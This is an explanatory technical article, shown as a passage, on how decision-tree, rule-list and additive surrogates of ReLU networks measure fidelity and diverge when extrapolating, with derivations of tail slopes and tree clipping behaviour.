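# How tree, rule and additive surrogates diverge from ReLU networks outside the training data

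## Surrogate models, fidelity and the meaning of "outside the training data"

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to copy the outputs of a more complicated one, here a trained neural network. The surrogate is typically a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a sum of one-feature curves, small enough for a person to read. People study the surrogate to draw conclusions about the network, but those conclusions are only as reliable as the match between the two models. Researchers normally check that match on inputs similar to those used for fitting. On other inputs, the outputs can differ widely because each kind of model extrapolates differently.

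In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik trained networks to classify patients in the Cleveland heart-disease data, which hold 13 features for each of 303 patients. They then replaced the true diagnoses with each network's predictions and grew a decision tree on those labels. The trees averaged about 12 internal nodes, and their predictions matched those of their networks for 94.1% of patients held back from training.

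A tree can be trained directly on the diagnoses, without a network, but it often predicts worse. On the heart data, the standard tree learner C4.5 reached 71.0% accuracy against the true diagnoses, compared with 84.5% for the network and 81.8% for the tree copied from it. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) give another reason for copying, which is that the accurate model can stay in use while an analyst looks for its faults in the readable copy. In their workshop paper of the same year, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, ten networks were trained to identify the origin of wines, and five did very well and five poorly. The feature "chlorides" appeared near the top of the extracted trees for almost all of the poor networks and almost none of the good ones.

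The method dates from the mid-1990s. Most earlier techniques for extracting rules worked only with certain network architectures or training methods. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, needs only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. Before choosing each split, it generates artificial inputs and labels them with the network until it has at least 1,000 examples. Bastani and colleagues refined the sampling by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data and drawing new inputs from it at each node. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on a tool for querying explanations, implements the basic procedure in five lines of Python, which train a network, predict labels with it, and fit a tree of depth three to the predictions.

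### The model families

A ReLU unit (rectified linear unit) takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A network with one hidden layer adds up $m$ such units:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \max(0,\ w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $x$ is the list of feature values, and training determines the weights $w_j$ and $v_j$ and the constants $b_j$ and $c$. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next. For classification, the network computes one number per class and predicts the class with the largest number. Each unit is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other, so the whole function is made of linear pieces, and far from the data it continues in straight lines.

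A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests such as "age ≤ 40" until it arrives at a final cell, called a leaf. With leaves $R_1, \dots, R_M$ and one stored output $c_m$ per leaf, the tree is

$$g(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m\, \mathbf{1}[x \in R_m]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the input falls in that leaf and 0 otherwise. Every input in a leaf gets the same output, however far out it lies.

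A rule list is a column of if-then statements read from the top. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, print one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, yes for anyone with more than three priors, and no for everybody else. In symbols, with conditions $p_1, \dots, p_K$, answers $q_1, \dots, q_K$ and a default answer $q_0$,

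$$g(x) = q_k \ \text{ for the smallest } k \text{ such that } p_k(x) \text{ is true, and } q_0 \text{ if there is none}$$

A 22-year-old with five priors fails the first two conditions and meets the third. Angelino and colleagues note that every rule list is a decision tree and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list. The two families therefore extrapolate in the same way.

An additive model gives each feature its own curve, the shape function $s_j$, and adds the heights of the curves:

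$$g(x) = \beta_0 + s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_p(x_p)$$

Linear regression is an additive model in which each feature's curve is a straight line. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) write any prediction function as the sum of a constant, terms for single features, and terms for pairs of features, triples and so on. The additive model keeps only the constant and the single-feature terms, so it cannot express an effect of income that depends on age.

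### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the degree to which the surrogate's outputs match the original network's. When the outputs are numbers, the usual measure is R². On inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $\bar f$ for the network's mean output,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (g(x_i) - f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar f)^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared gaps, where a gap is the absolute difference between the two outputs at one input. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the network's mean scores 0. R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model*, the manual page for a widely used package, gives a different formula, which divides the variance of the differences by the variance of the network's predictions. A surrogate that was 10 units too high everywhere would get a perfect score under that formula, because its differences would have zero variance.

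When the outputs are classes, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the labels agree. Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, who fit rule lists to classifiers, write it as

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

Neither formula uses the true outcomes. Accuracy compares a model's predictions with what happened, while fidelity compares them with another model's predictions, so a surrogate can have excellent fidelity to a bad network. Bastani and colleagues accept this openly. They hold that "a better approximation of f is a better interpretation of f", whatever the quality of f.

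On the heart data, the tree repeated nearly all of the network's mistakes, as a faithful copy should. The network misclassified 15.5% of the test patients and the tree 18.2%. They disagreed on only 5.9%, and they must disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so both were wrong on at least (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2 = 13.9% of patients. On a second data set, of DNA sequences called promoters, the tree's accuracy was 87.6% and its fidelity 85.7%, so it matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched the network.

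Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a wider gap between fidelity and accuracy in a regression task. A ReLU network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87 against the true costs. A linear surrogate copied that network with a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² against the true costs was 0.67, below the 0.78 of an ordinary linear regression trained on the costs themselves. Both linear models were fitted by least squares, so apart from sampling noise they can differ only if the network's errors have an offset or a linear trend. The surrogate therefore most likely reproduced a systematic error of the network. This is useful for understanding what the network does, but the plain regression is the better choice for predicting insurance costs.

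### What a fidelity score covers

Craven and Shavlik computed fidelity on test-set examples, as did Bastani and colleagues, and this is still the normal practice. The test set is drawn at random from the same data as the training set. Adding a million to a finished surrogate's output at every input unlike any in those data would leave its fidelity unchanged, so the score carries no information about such inputs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes fidelity as a function of both the surrogate and a "use set" of inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates empirical fidelity from the much stronger requirement that the two models be equal at every input in the domain of interest.

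Artificial inputs widen the coverage only a little. Ming and colleagues estimate the joint distribution of the training data, sample from it and label the samples with the original model, so the new inputs mostly resemble the old ones. TREPAN goes further because it draws each feature separately from that feature's own distribution, so its queries can combine values that never occur together in the data. Those queries help to shape the tree, but the 94.1% fidelity was measured on real patients and does not show how well the tree copies the network on the unusual combinations. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, their tree agrees with the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited samples, with high probability under the fitted input distribution. This guarantee does not cover regions to which that distribution gives no probability, and it does not establish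 how close either tree is to the network.

High fidelity on thousands of inputs does not establish that a surrogate has found the network's underlying rule or will match the network on other inputs. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses the term external fidelity for agreement of outputs, and points out that it does not guarantee a faithful decision process. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) describe simplified versions of language models that matched the originals on familiar data but less well on new kinds of input.

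Analysts still draw conclusions about inputs outside the training data. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They had computed the controller by dynamic programming, so it was not a neural network. The tree treated left and right differently, and they inferred that the controller might do badly if the pole started to fall in the other direction. The warning is sensible and probably correct, but the tree's test-set fidelity is no evidence that the tree matches the controller in those situations.

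### Three ways for an input to be new

"Outside the training data" can mean several things, and fidelity relates to each differently. Suppose a bank fits a network and a surrogate to data on 1,000 customers aged 20 to 60, with incomes from $10,000 to $100,000. Income tends to rise with age. Nobody under 25 earns more than $40,000, and only three customers over 55 earn less than $20,000. The smallest and largest values of each feature define a box called the training range.

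Customers like a 57-year-old who earns $18,000 are in the data but rare, at 0.3% of the total. If the surrogate gave all of them the wrong label, label agreement would fall by only 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to miss. R² is somewhat more sensitive. A gap of three standard deviations of the network's output on 0.3% of inputs lowers it by 0.003 × 9, or about 0.03. Tree-growing procedures also give rare inputs low priority. TREPAN always expands the node with the largest product of the share of inputs that reach it and the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A node with 40% of the inputs and 2% disagreement scores 0.008, so TREPAN expands it before a node with 0.3% of the inputs and total disagreement, which scores 0.003.

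Rare inputs are nevertheless the mild case, because the fidelity measured on ordinary data still limits the average gap between surrogate and network. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes this case as one where the ratio of the new data's density to the training density is bounded. If no kind of customer becomes more than κ times as common as before, the mean squared gap can grow at most κ-fold. If poor customers over 55 rise from 0.3% to 30% of all customers, κ is 100 and the guarantee is weak.

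No finite κ exists for a 22-year-old who earns $95,000, because the training density there is zero. Each value lies inside the training range and appears in the data, but no customer has both. Netanyahu and colleagues call such inputs "out-of-combination"; a plainer term is "unseen combination". For example, a toy network with the single unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 0 at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (1, 1). An additive surrogate fitted to the first three points matches them exactly with two flat curves, but it also outputs 0 at the fourth, where the network outputs 1.

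Scholbeck and colleagues cite another definition, which counts an input as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. They object that the hull may include large empty areas. They also describe an alternative, due to Giles Hooker, that compares the density of the data, P, with a uniform density U over the box and flags an input when U / (U + P) exceeds one half. In the bank example, the rich 22-year-old scores 1, and the poor 57-year-old scores about 0.8 if the three rare customers are spread evenly over their corner of the box. This test flags both, so it doesn't separate regions with no data from regions with little data, a distinction that matters for fidelity.

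The hull has a further drawback when there are many features. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) repeats the common observation that most test points then lie outside it. By that standard, nearly every prediction is an extrapolation, even on an ordinary test set. With dozens of features, almost every new customer is also, strictly speaking, a new combination of values. Test-set fidelity covers the combinations that the same population keeps producing but not those it never produces, and in practice the border between the two is a matter of degree.

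A 75-year-old who earns $50,000 is outside the training range, which anyone can check one feature at a time. Inside the box formed by the features' training ranges, the gap between a ReLU network and a tree may be large, but it is bounded, because the network is continuous and the tree has only finitely many outputs. Outside the box, age or income can increase indefinitely. The tree repeats the constant of its outermost leaf while the network may follow a sloping line, so the gap can grow without limit.

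## How ReLU networks predict outside their training data

The bank's network, fitted to customers aged 20 to 60, uses the same calculation for a 75-year-old as for everyone else. As the inputs move in any fixed direction, the network's output eventually follows a straight line. The weights determine the line's slope and where it begins, but the training data may not determine all of those weights.

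### Linear regions

A ReLU unit is active for an input if its weighted sum is positive, and inactive otherwise. For a single input, the ReLU step in a layer therefore has the same effect as multiplication by a diagonal matrix $D$ that has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. A network with two hidden layers becomes

$$f(x) = W_3 D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

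where $W_l$ and $b_l$ hold the weights and constants of layer $l$. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$f(x) = Vx + a, \qquad V = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1, \qquad a = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3$$

Here $V$ and $a$ depend on $x$ only through the matrices $D$. All inputs that activate the same units therefore share the same $V$ and $a$. On this set of inputs, called a linear region, the network is affine, meaning its output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) derive the same form for any number of layers and note that convolutions, skip connections and pooling also leave the network piecewise affine.

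Within a region, each hidden unit's sum is either positive everywhere or positive nowhere. Once the pattern in the earlier layers is fixed, that sum is affine in $x$, so the region lies on one side of a flat surface. A region of a network with $N$ hidden units is therefore the intersection of $N$ half-spaces, which makes it convex. There are at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

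A ray consists of the inputs $x_0 + tv$ reached by starting at $x_0$ and moving ever further in the direction $v$. Because the regions are convex, a ray that leaves one never re-enters it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. Hein and colleagues state this as Lemma 3.1 for rays that start at the origin, but a different starting point only changes the constants $b_1$ in the first layer, so the lemma holds for every ray. In the last region, the output changes at a constant rate, the tail slope. In a classifier, every class score therefore eventually changes linearly along the ray, and for almost every direction the confidence in one class approaches 100%.

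### A formula for the tail slope

For a network with one hidden layer, the tail slope follows directly from the weights. Write the network as

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

with $a_i$ for the output weights, so that $v$ can stand for the direction. On the ray, the sum inside unit $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot (x_0 + tv) + b_i = (w_i \cdot x_0 + b_i) + t\,(w_i \cdot v)$$

It changes at the constant rate $w_i \cdot v$. If the rate is positive, the unit is active for all large $t$ and adds $a_i (w_i \cdot v)$ to the slope. If the rate is negative, the unit is eventually inactive and adds nothing. If the rate is zero, the unit's output stays constant along the ray. The tail slope is therefore

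$$S(v) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot v)$$

Unit $i$ switches on or off at

$$t_i = -\frac{w_i \cdot x_0 + b_i}{w_i \cdot v}$$

and the largest positive $t_i$ marks the last kink. Beyond it the output is exactly straight.

The tail slope $S(v)$ does not depend on the starting point or the constants $b_i$, so parallel rays have the same tail slope. The starting point and constants do affect where the kinks lie and how high the line runs. Parallel rays also share a tail slope in deeper networks, where it equals the output at $v$ of the same network with all these constants set to zero. This is because dividing the input and the values in every layer by $t$ turns the input into $v + x_0/t$ and each constant $b$ into $b/t$, and both $x_0/t$ and $b/t$ vanish as $t$ grows.

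As an example, take a network with two features and three hidden units:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 3\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2 - 10) + \max(0,\ 2 - x_1)$$

Suppose that both features range from 0 to 3 in the training data. The table follows four rays from the point (0, 0).

| Direction $v$ | Rates $w_i \cdot v$ of the three units | Tail slope | Last kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 1, −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | t = 10 |
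| (0, 1) | 1, −1, 0 | 2 | t = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 0, −1 | 4 | t = 2 |
| (0, −1) | −1, 1, 0 | −3 | t = 10 |

The network's slope along (1, 1) is 4, whereas a linear function's would be 1, the sum of the slopes along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network's slope is 2 along (0, 1) and −3 along (0, −1), but reversing a direction would change only the sign of a linear function's slope.

In the first row, the output is 4 at (3, 0), the edge of the training range, and rises by 2 per unit of $x_1$ until it reaches 18 at $x_1 = 10$. There the second ReLU unit switches on, and the output then falls by 1 per unit of $x_1$. An analyst who extended the slope measured at the edge of the data would therefore get the sign of the slope beyond $x_1 = 10$ wrong.

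### How soon the line begins

Hein's lemma applies to this example, but it does not limit how far out the last kink can be. The second unit is inactive on the whole training square, so the training error does not depend on its weights. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves them at their random initial values or at the values set by an earlier training step. How common such distant kinks are in practice depends on training.

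Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied this for networks trained by gradient descent. Their proofs assume the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, its random initial weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Each single weight then hardly moves, and the output is effectively a linear function of the changes in the weights $\theta$:

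$$f(\theta, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Training becomes a linear regression with the entries of the gradient as its features. The neural tangent kernel $K(x, x')$ is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, averaged over the random initial weights. If the initial output is ignored, the trained network predicts

$$f(x) = \big(K(x, x_1), \dots, K(x, x_n)\big)\, K_{\text{train}}^{-1}\, y$$

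where $K_{\text{train}}$ holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs and $y$ the training outputs. Among all the functions in this regression that fit the data exactly, it is the one with the smallest coefficients.

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer (two layers of weights), trained in this regime with squared loss. For every direction $v$ there is a constant slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any step $h > 0$,

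$$\left| \frac{f(tv + hv) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v \right| < \varepsilon \quad \text{once } t \text{ is of order } 1/\varepsilon$$

The slope at distance $t$ from the origin thus differs from its final value by at most a constant times $1/t$.

The argument from finitely many regions does not apply to an infinitely wide network, which has infinitely many kinks. The proof instead estimates the share of units that have yet to switch. With a 1 appended for the constant term, the input $tv$ becomes $(tv, 1)$, which points in the same direction as $(v, 1/t)$. As $t$ grows, this vector turns towards $(v, 0)$, and the remaining angle is at most a constant times $1/t$. The units that have yet to switch are those whose boundary falls within that angle. The random weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so the share of such units is proportional to the angle.

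The constant in the bound depends on the training data and the direction, so the theorem does not give a distance in the units of the inputs, such as years or dollars. To study that distance, Xu and colleagues trained finite networks with two or four layers and widths from 64 to 512, in more than 2,000 combinations of data set and training settings. For each combination, they drew 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions along each one. The predictions started at the edge of the training data and extended beyond it by ten times the size of the training range. According to the main text, the R² of these fits was always above 0.99, but the appendix gives a more careful figure, with R² above 0.99 in over 96% of cases. This R² compares the line with the network's own outputs, so it measures fidelity to the network rather than accuracy.

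Xu and colleagues conclude that networks become linear almost immediately outside the data. Their R² is a lenient test of this because it covers such a long stretch. If an output stays flat for the first tenth of the stretch and then rises steadily, a straight line fitted to it still has an R² of about 0.997, even though the bend lies a full training range beyond the edge of the data. The experiments are good evidence that a single line describes most of the stretch, but they do not rule out kinks just outside the data, where a 75-year-old customer falls.

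Extrapolation also depends on how far the training data lie from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which all the training data lie extremely far from the origin in one direction and the network must predict near the origin. There, the output of a two-layer network in the kernel regime approaches a quadratic function. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the boundaries at which random units switch mostly pass close to the origin, so a ray crosses many of them there and few far away. A finite network is still piecewise linear, and its many small kinks together approximate the parabola. Subtracting the mean from every feature, a routine step before training, centers the data on the origin and avoids the problem.

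### When the slope is also correct

A ReLU network's linear predictions outside the training data can be accurate or inaccurate, and Xu and colleagues measured their error against the true function. For the nonlinear targets, every feature lay between -1 and 1 in the training data, while the test inputs reached as far as 10 in either direction. For the linear targets, the limits were 5 or 10 in training and 20 or 50 in testing. The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They succeeded on linear functions under many training settings and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the features' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

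A ReLU network that has fitted $x^2$ well between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at the right-hand edge, so beyond that edge its prediction is roughly $6x - 9$. At $x = 6$ this gives 27 where the true value is 36, and at $x = 30$ it gives 171 instead of 900.

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues gives a guarantee for linear targets, again assuming a two-layer network in the kernel regime. If the true function is $\beta \cdot x$ and the training inputs come from a region containing a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, the network converges to $\beta \cdot x$ everywhere as the number of examples grows. With $d$ features, $2d$ examples are enough if they consist of $d$ mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives.

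In their experiments, Xu and colleagues broke the condition by fixing one feature at 0.1 throughout the training data, or by allowing some features only positive or only negative values. Errors outside the training data then became much larger, although the target was still linear. The researchers compare this to images in which camels appear only in deserts, so whole combinations of features are missing.

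The bank's raw data would fail the condition too, since age and income are always positive. Subtracting the means puts customers on every side of the origin, so the condition probably holds. But the theorem applies in the limit of infinite data. If only a handful of customers are both younger and richer than average, the network has few examples in that direction, and its slope there could be far from correct even for a linear target.

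The guarantee plausibly extends to some nonlinear targets. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, separate two requirements. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, which for ReLU means that the target is piecewise affine, and the data must determine which piecewise affine function it is. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers $|x|$ and extrapolates it with almost no error, because the data cover both linear pieces. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if it is trained on only three of them, it cannot predict the other forty-seven.

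### How far the data determine the slope

With a single feature and a penalty on large weights, it is possible to say exactly which data points fix the tail. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, considers all networks with one hidden layer of any width, plus a separate linear term, that pass through every data point. Among these, Hanin selects the ones with the smallest sum of squared unit weights, and proves that they all follow the line through the last two data points and continue it forever. With the points ordered from left to right, the right-hand tail slope is

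$$S = \frac{y_m - y_{m-1}}{x_m - x_{m-1}}$$

and the first two points fix the left-hand tail in the same way. The reason is that minimising the squared weights amounts to minimising the total change of slope along the curve. A kink beyond the last point would add to that total without improving the fit.

So very little data determines the network's predictions outside the training range. Suppose the last two records are a cost of 500 at age 59 and a cost of 520 at age 60. The network then adds 20 a year and predicts 920 at age 80. If the last cost were 490 instead, it would subtract 10 a year and predict 290. Changing one record by 30 therefore moves the prediction by 630. Networks that smooth over noise instead of passing through every point should be less sensitive. Hanin's selection rule also does not penalize the linear term or the units' constants, which is not standard practice. The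 paper leaves it as an open problem whether gradient descent with a vanishing penalty arrives at such a network.

Shen and Meinshausen (2023) are much more pessimistic, writing in *Engression* that neural networks outside their training data "often exhibit uncontrollable behaviour". They show a network with 100 hidden units that fits a cubic function almost perfectly between −2 and 2 but departs from it outside that range. They also cite Dong and Ma, who showed that two-layer networks can agree perfectly on one distribution of inputs and differ greatly on a wider one.

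The two-feature network above has this property. Changing the weight of its second unit from −3 to 0 or 3 leaves every output on the training square the same, but changes the tail slope along (1, 0) from −1 to 2 or 5, respectively. A penalty on large weights would favour 0, while nothing in plain gradient descent favours any of the three. "Uncontrollable" therefore seems a fair description of the slope of a network trained without such a penalty, but it is too strong for the form of the extrapolation, which the architecture fixes before training.

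After training, anyone who has the weights can compute the slope from the formula. A surrogate fitted only to the network's outputs on ordinary inputs cannot determine the slope, because those outputs are the same for all three versions of the second unit.

Measurements confirm that networks with similar fits make different predictions outside the training data, although they mostly record outputs rather than slopes. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda trained networks with 512 hidden units on four simple functions, repeated the training 21 times, and plotted the median prediction with a band containing 90% of the runs. In *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics* (2023), ten networks learned $\cos 2x$ from 50 samples between −2 and 2, and the variance between their predictions rose outside that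 range.

A single training run can produce the same spread. In *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020), physicists fitted a network to the outputs of nuclear models and kept training after the error had levelled off, saving 100 versions of the weights, one every 1,000 passes through the data. The versions nearly coincided on the training data, but for isotopes with more neutrons than any in the data, they soon differed by far more than the network's typical error.

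Shen and Meinshausen suggest using this spread as a warning, by training several networks and distrusting predictions where they disagree. This works only if the networks disagree wherever training data are missing. In *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles and Bayesian neural networks on predicting deaths in intensive care. The models predicted well on familiar patients but severely underestimated uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. These models were transformers, which are more complex than small ReLU networks, so the result may not carry over. It is still a reason not to treat agreement between training runs as proof that the data determine predictions outside their range.

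### Other activation functions

Everything so far depends on the shape of the ReLU far from zero. The functions tanh and sigmoid level off on both sides, and networks built from them level off too. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove this layer by layer for a single feature. As $x$ grows, the sum inside each first-layer unit grows in proportion, unless its weight is zero, and the unit's output approaches a constant exponentially fast. The next layer then receives nearly constant inputs, and so on up to the output, which satisfies

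$$|f(x) - f_\infty| \le C e^{-\kappa x}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $\kappa$. With several features, Ziyin and colleagues show that the limit of a tanh network depends on the direction.

The plateau need not be near the outputs at the edge of the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The largest output in that range is 9, but the network's two tails levelled off near 20 and 23. Some other networks with many input features also drift towards a constant, for different reasons.

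*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks on one task, predicting soil settlement over ten years after training on data from the first two. All three fitted the training data with a typical error of 2 to 3 mm. Over the remaining eight years, the typical error against the true values was 104 mm for ReLU and 32 mm for tanh and sigmoid. At year ten, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm of settlement, 190 mm too much. Real settlement slows down and stops, so this task favours activation functions that level off.

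GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below it. A single GELU unit approaches zero on one side and a sloping line on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of 15 trained GELU networks grew without bound on both sides. The tail slope formula, which holds for GELU in the limit, explains why. Units with positive input weights produce the right-hand tail, units with negative input weights produce the left-hand tail, and a network normally has both kinds. In the one exception, all the input weights were positive after training, so the left-hand tail was flat.

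Rocha and colleagues also measured the slopes of a GELU network with 64 hidden units, trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Of the hidden units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's output rose by 5.50 for each unit of $x$ moving outwards on the right and by 5.93 on the left, matching the sums of the weights. The target is symmetric, so the difference of about 8% must come from the training run or the initial weights. According to Ziyin and colleagues, Swish and leaky ReLU also behave like ReLU far from the training data.

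If a network has layers that multiply two functions of the input, its output need not become a straight line far from the data. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys such layers, including the gated linear unit, which outputs $(Wz) * \sigma(Vz)$, where $*$ multiplies entry by entry. If $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the gate settles at a constant along a ray, and the product still ends in a straight line. If the gate can grow, as with ReLU in place of the sigmoid, both factors can grow in proportion to the distance $t$ along the ray, and the product in proportion to $t^2$. Stacking $N$ layers that each multiply two linear functions of their input gives a polynomial of degree up to $2^N$. Curvature improves predictions outside the training data only if it matches the target's. Xu and colleagues trained networks with $x^2$ as the activation function on quadratic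 targets. The two-layer networks extrapolated well, but the four-layer networks, which compute polynomials of degree up to eight, did not.

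## How trees and rule lists predict outside their training data

A decision tree whose splits each test a single feature gives the bank's 75-year-old customer the same output as a 60-year-old with the same income, because 60 is the highest age in its training data. The same is true of forests and boosted sums of such trees. But the outputs of rule lists and trees with slanted splits can still jump outside the training range.

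### Clipping to the training range

A tree learner usually picks each threshold from the midpoints between neighbouring values of a feature in the training data, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (Numata and Tanaka, 2020) describes. If the two oldest customers are 59 and 60, the highest candidate threshold for age is 59.5. A threshold of 60 or more would put every customer on the same side.

Let $l_j$ and $u_j$ be the smallest and largest values of feature $j$ in the data. Every threshold $\tau$ on that feature then satisfies $l_j < \tau < u_j$. Clipping an input means moving each feature that lies outside its range to the nearest end of the range:

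$$\text{clip}(x)_j = \min\big(\max(x_j,\ l_j),\ u_j\big)$$

Clipping never changes the answer to a test $x_j \le \tau$. If $x_j$ is above $u_j$, then $x_j$ and $u_j$ both exceed $\tau$, so the answer is no before and after clipping. If $x_j$ is below $l_j$, the answer is yes both times. The input and its clipped copy therefore take the same branch at every split and arrive in the same leaf:

$$g(x) = g(\text{clip}(x)) \quad \text{for every } x$$

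Shen and Meinshausen put this in words when they write that tree ensembles apply the nearest feature value from the training data.

The relevant range for a surrogate is the range of the inputs used to fit it. Bastani and colleagues fit their trees to artificial inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, and a few of those inputs may lie above 60 years or $100,000. The box for such a tree is then somewhat larger than the box for the network's training data, but the same argument applies.

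A tree's tail slope is zero on any ray, because its output is constant once every feature that changes along the ray has passed its last threshold. The output can still jump after one feature has left its training range, as long as another is changing within its own. The output can also stop depending on a feature well inside that feature's training range. If the highest threshold on age is 52.5 and the oldest customer is 60, the tree's output does not change with age above 52.5.

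The clipped input may itself be an unseen combination. A 22-year-old who earns $250,000 becomes a 22-year-old who earns $100,000, and nobody under 25 in the bank's data earns more than $40,000. Consider two small trees:

- The first tree tests income. It outputs 8 for customers above $40,000, and for the rest it outputs 2 if they are under 25 and 5 otherwise.
- The second tree tests age. It outputs 2 for customers under 25, and for the rest it outputs 8 above $40,000 and 5 otherwise.

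The two trees differ only in the order of their splits and agree on every customer in the data, but the first outputs 8 for the rich 22-year-old and the second outputs 2. Clipping determines which point in the box supplies the output. If that point is in a part of the box without training data, the output can depend on arbitrary choices of the tree learner.

A learner that does not use midpoints can break the identity slightly. Numata and Tanaka draw each threshold from a normal distribution centred on the midpoint of two neighbouring values $x_1 < x_2$, with standard deviation $(x_2 - x_1)/2k$. With $k = 1$, about 16% of the thresholds fall above $x_2$. If $x_2$ is the largest value in the data, such a threshold lies outside the training range, and the identity holds only for a wider box. They recommend a $k$ of at least 3 and use 5, which makes this very rare. (Their trees also have linear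 functions in the leaves, so the outputs do not go flat.)

### Forests and boosted trees

A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the training data. A resample contains only values from the full data, so every threshold in the forest lies inside the full training range. Clipping the input to that range therefore leaves the forest's output unchanged too.

A forest's output also stays within the range of its training targets. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) derives this from the fact that each tree outputs an average of targets and the forest averages those averages. With training targets $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the result is

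$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x) = 1$$

A surrogate's targets are the network's outputs. If those range from 0 to 18 on the fitting data, a forest surrogate cannot output more than 18 for any input, even one where the network outputs 500.

*Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) shows this in a forest that predicts a planet's radius from properties of the planet and its star. The researchers varied one property at a time and held the others fixed. The heaviest star in the training sample had 2.8 times the mass of the Sun, and the coolest was at 2,560 K. Beyond those limits, the forest returned the highest or lowest radius it had reached within the sample.

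A forest can only predict values within the range of its training targets, which is sometimes an advantage. *ForeCal* (2024) uses a forest to correct the probabilities that a neural network assigns to its predictions. Because the forest is fitted to targets between 0 and 1, its outputs also stay between 0 and 1. The paper notes that boosted trees and neural networks don't guarantee this.

Boosted trees lack it because they add instead of averaging. The learner typically starts from the mean target, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds that tree to the model and repeats. *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees* (2022) writes the prediction as a sum of one leaf value from each of the $T$ trees:

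$$g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t(x)$$

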